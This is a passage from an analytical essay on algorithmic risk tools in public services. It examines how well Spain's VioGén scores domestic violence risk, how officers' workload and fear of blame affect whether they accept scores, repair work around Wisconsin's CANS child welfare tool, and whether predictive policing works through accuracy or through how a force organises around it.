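Of the 98 women who were killed after the tool assessed them, 55 had scores in the two lowest categories. This does not prove that the tool fails, because most of the women it assesses have low scores. In 2024, 83% of active cases were in those two categories, so if the scores had been worthless, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in them. On these figures, a woman with a medium or higher score was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The comparison is rough, because the deaths come from earlier years than the 83%, and because protection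 may have saved some women with high scores. The ministry adds that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that others involved a different partner.

Murder is also too rare for a score to pick out most victims. The 247 deaths average about 15 a year. If 56% of those women had low or negligible scores, as in the judicial reports, about eight women with such scores were killed each year, compared with about 76,000 women who had such scores in 2024. Other violence is much more common, and an officer with time to ask more questions would have a better chance of finding the women who face it.

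VioGén predicts repeat violence moderately well. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2017 study by the program's own team, which found an area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that, given one woman who will be attacked again and one who won't, the program gives the first a higher score roughly 66 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

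Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available, but later told the New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. Both can be true, because a score can rank women by risk fairly well even if the police don't prevent more attacks. The ministry says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. This doesn't show that VioGén caused the fall, because courts, services for victims and women's willingness to report violence may also have changed.

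### The revision of VioGén

Spain has since revised both the program and the procedure, after questions about the system's effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). VioGén 2 came into use in October 2024, with new questions and recalibrated algorithms (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). A new protocol, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), took effect on 1 July 2025. The risk levels are now low, medium, high and extreme, and the old "negligible" level has been removed.

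Dropping that word may make officers less likely to dismiss a case, but it doesn't by itself give more women stronger protection. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) lists 87,937 low-risk cases out of about 103,500, or 85%, close to the combined 83% in the two lowest levels in 2024. The police may close a low-risk case only in exceptional circumstances, after seeing the woman in person and reassessing the risk, and if no court order is in force.

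Madrid's regional government wants a further review. Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026) reports that partners or former partners killed eight women in the region in 2025, and that four of them were in VioGén, all rated low risk. A regional minister concluded that the algorithms do not work, but four deaths are too few to show that. If 56% of victims have low scores, as in the earlier judicial reports, there is about a one in ten chance that all four would have low scores.

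### Workload and blame

The same minister said that the region had about one protection officer for every 100 women. Suppose an officer has 30 hours a week for 100 women, or 18 minutes each. If she spends two hours on each of five women in serious danger, the other 95 get less than 13 minutes each. Raising one more woman's risk level would take time from all the others, so the officer has a reason to accept a low score even if she suspects it is wrong. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the specialist unit in Malaga deals with about ten new reports of violence a day.

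Fear of blame can lead officers either to accept a low score or to raise it. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. An officer who accepts a low score can point to it if something goes wrong, much as Albright thinks Kentucky's judges could point to a lenient recommendation. But an officer might also raise a score to avoid having to explain a death. The 95% acceptance rate suggests that this fear seldom changes the score. Like the low override rate in Poland, however, it does not show why officers accept the scores.

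Supervisors' questions can influence whether officers are more afraid of overriding a score or of accepting it. If a sergeant questions only overrides, officers learn that accepting the score is safe. If the sergeant also picks a few accepted low scores each week and asks for the reasons, officers have to be ready to defend those too. In Chicago, senior officers hardly asked about the list, so a commander risked little by ignoring it.

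### Repair work in a Wisconsin agency

Officials may also resist a tool because it conflicts with what their profession has taught them. Saxena and Guha studied a non-profit child welfare agency in Wisconsin for two years, observing 80 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. State rules require the agency to use an algorithm called CANS, which assesses a child's mental health needs, recommends one of five levels of foster care and calculates what the state pays the foster parents.

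Sixteen of the 20 staff said CANS had harmed social work practice because it did not properly account for trauma. Sixteen also said they had to use the placement it recommended, although children were more likely to find stability with relatives. CANS also did not factor in the shortage of foster homes, so it could recommend a placement that did not exist.

This left caseworkers with what Saxena and Guha call repair work, the extra work of restoring decisions and procedures that a tool has disrupted. For example, if CANS recommends a specialised home and none has a free bed, a caseworker has to find somewhere else for the child to go. Case managers at the agency handle about 20 cases each and have to fit this work around home visits, assessments and driving children to appointments. Counting only how often staff followed CANS would miss this extra work.

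The agency also used a simple tool called 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients", to plan services around a family's trauma. Fifteen of the 20 staff said their decisions started from it. Saxena and Guha report that it led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

This fits the idea that embedding matters but does not prove it. CANS and 7ei also differ in purpose, in their effect on payments and in how well they suit social workers' beliefs, so the investment is only one possible reason for the different results. The researchers deliberately interviewed experienced staff, and only two of the 20 were case managers. Most case managers leave within two years, so people who found 7ei a burden may already have gone. The study used observation and interviews without a comparison group, so it cannot show that families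 did better because of the tool.

### Staff who interpret predictions for others

Some organisations give the work of interpreting a tool to specialists. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022), by Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, describes this arrangement in the Dutch police, which they observed for more than two years. Intelligence officers had to translate the output of a crime prediction system for police managers. At first they mainly passed the predictions on, later they interpreted them, and eventually they selected what managers would see. They could not find out how the system reached its predictions, and in the end they substituted their own judgement.

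A manager could then follow a colleague's choices while believing they were an algorithm's. This may have been an improvement, because the intelligence officers had knowledge of local crime that the system lacked. But researchers who compared crime with and without the system would attribute the officers' choices to the software. Similarly, Chicago's headquarters changed the list before it reached the districts, so researchers who study only the districts' version are studying the model and those changes together.

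### Accuracy or embedding?

The rival view is that a tool's effect depends mainly on how good its predictions are. Mohler et al. (2015) found evidence for this in a field experiment on police patrols. Their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated crime analyst did. Patrols that used the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that used the analyst's had no significant effect. If the patrols otherwise worked alike, better predictions probably explain the difference. However, the analyst's patrols may still have had some effect despite the non-significant result, and Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of the software co-wrote the study.

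Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the Delft participants made fewer mistakes with tools that were right only half the time. In the child protection trials, similar scores also had different effects, though chance and differences between the counties may explain much of that.

The two explanations are compatible, because the benefit of a tool depends on accuracy multiplied by what officials do with it. Suppose that 100 of an office's 1,000 cases will end in serious harm, and that the office has time to act on 100 cases. A weaker tool includes 40 of the endangered people among the 100 it flags, and a better tool includes 60. In a poorly organised office, officials prevent the harm in 20% of the correctly flagged cases, and in a well-organised one they prevent it in 70%:

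| | Poorly organised office | Well-organised office |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker tool | 8 cases prevented | 28 cases prevented |
| Better tool | 12 cases prevented | 42 cases prevented |

The better tool prevents only four more cases in the poorly organised office but 14 more in the well-organised one. With other numbers, accuracy could matter more than organisation, but a failure in either would still remove most of the benefit of the other. Chicago seems to have had both problems. Its list missed nearly all the homicide victims, and commanders did not know what to do with it.

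The experiments among these police studies provide causal evidence about predictions, but not about embedding. Shreveport chose at random which districts received predictions, but left each command to devise its own procedure. RAND recommends that future trials give both groups the same instructions and patrol hours, so that only the maps differ, which would be a better test of accuracy. To test embedding, a police force would have to give every district the same map and randomly choose which ones also get a dedicated sergeant, fixed instructions and patrols free from routine calls. It would need more than three pairs of districts. With five pairs, the better-organised district would come out ahead in every pair by chance alone only one time in 32.
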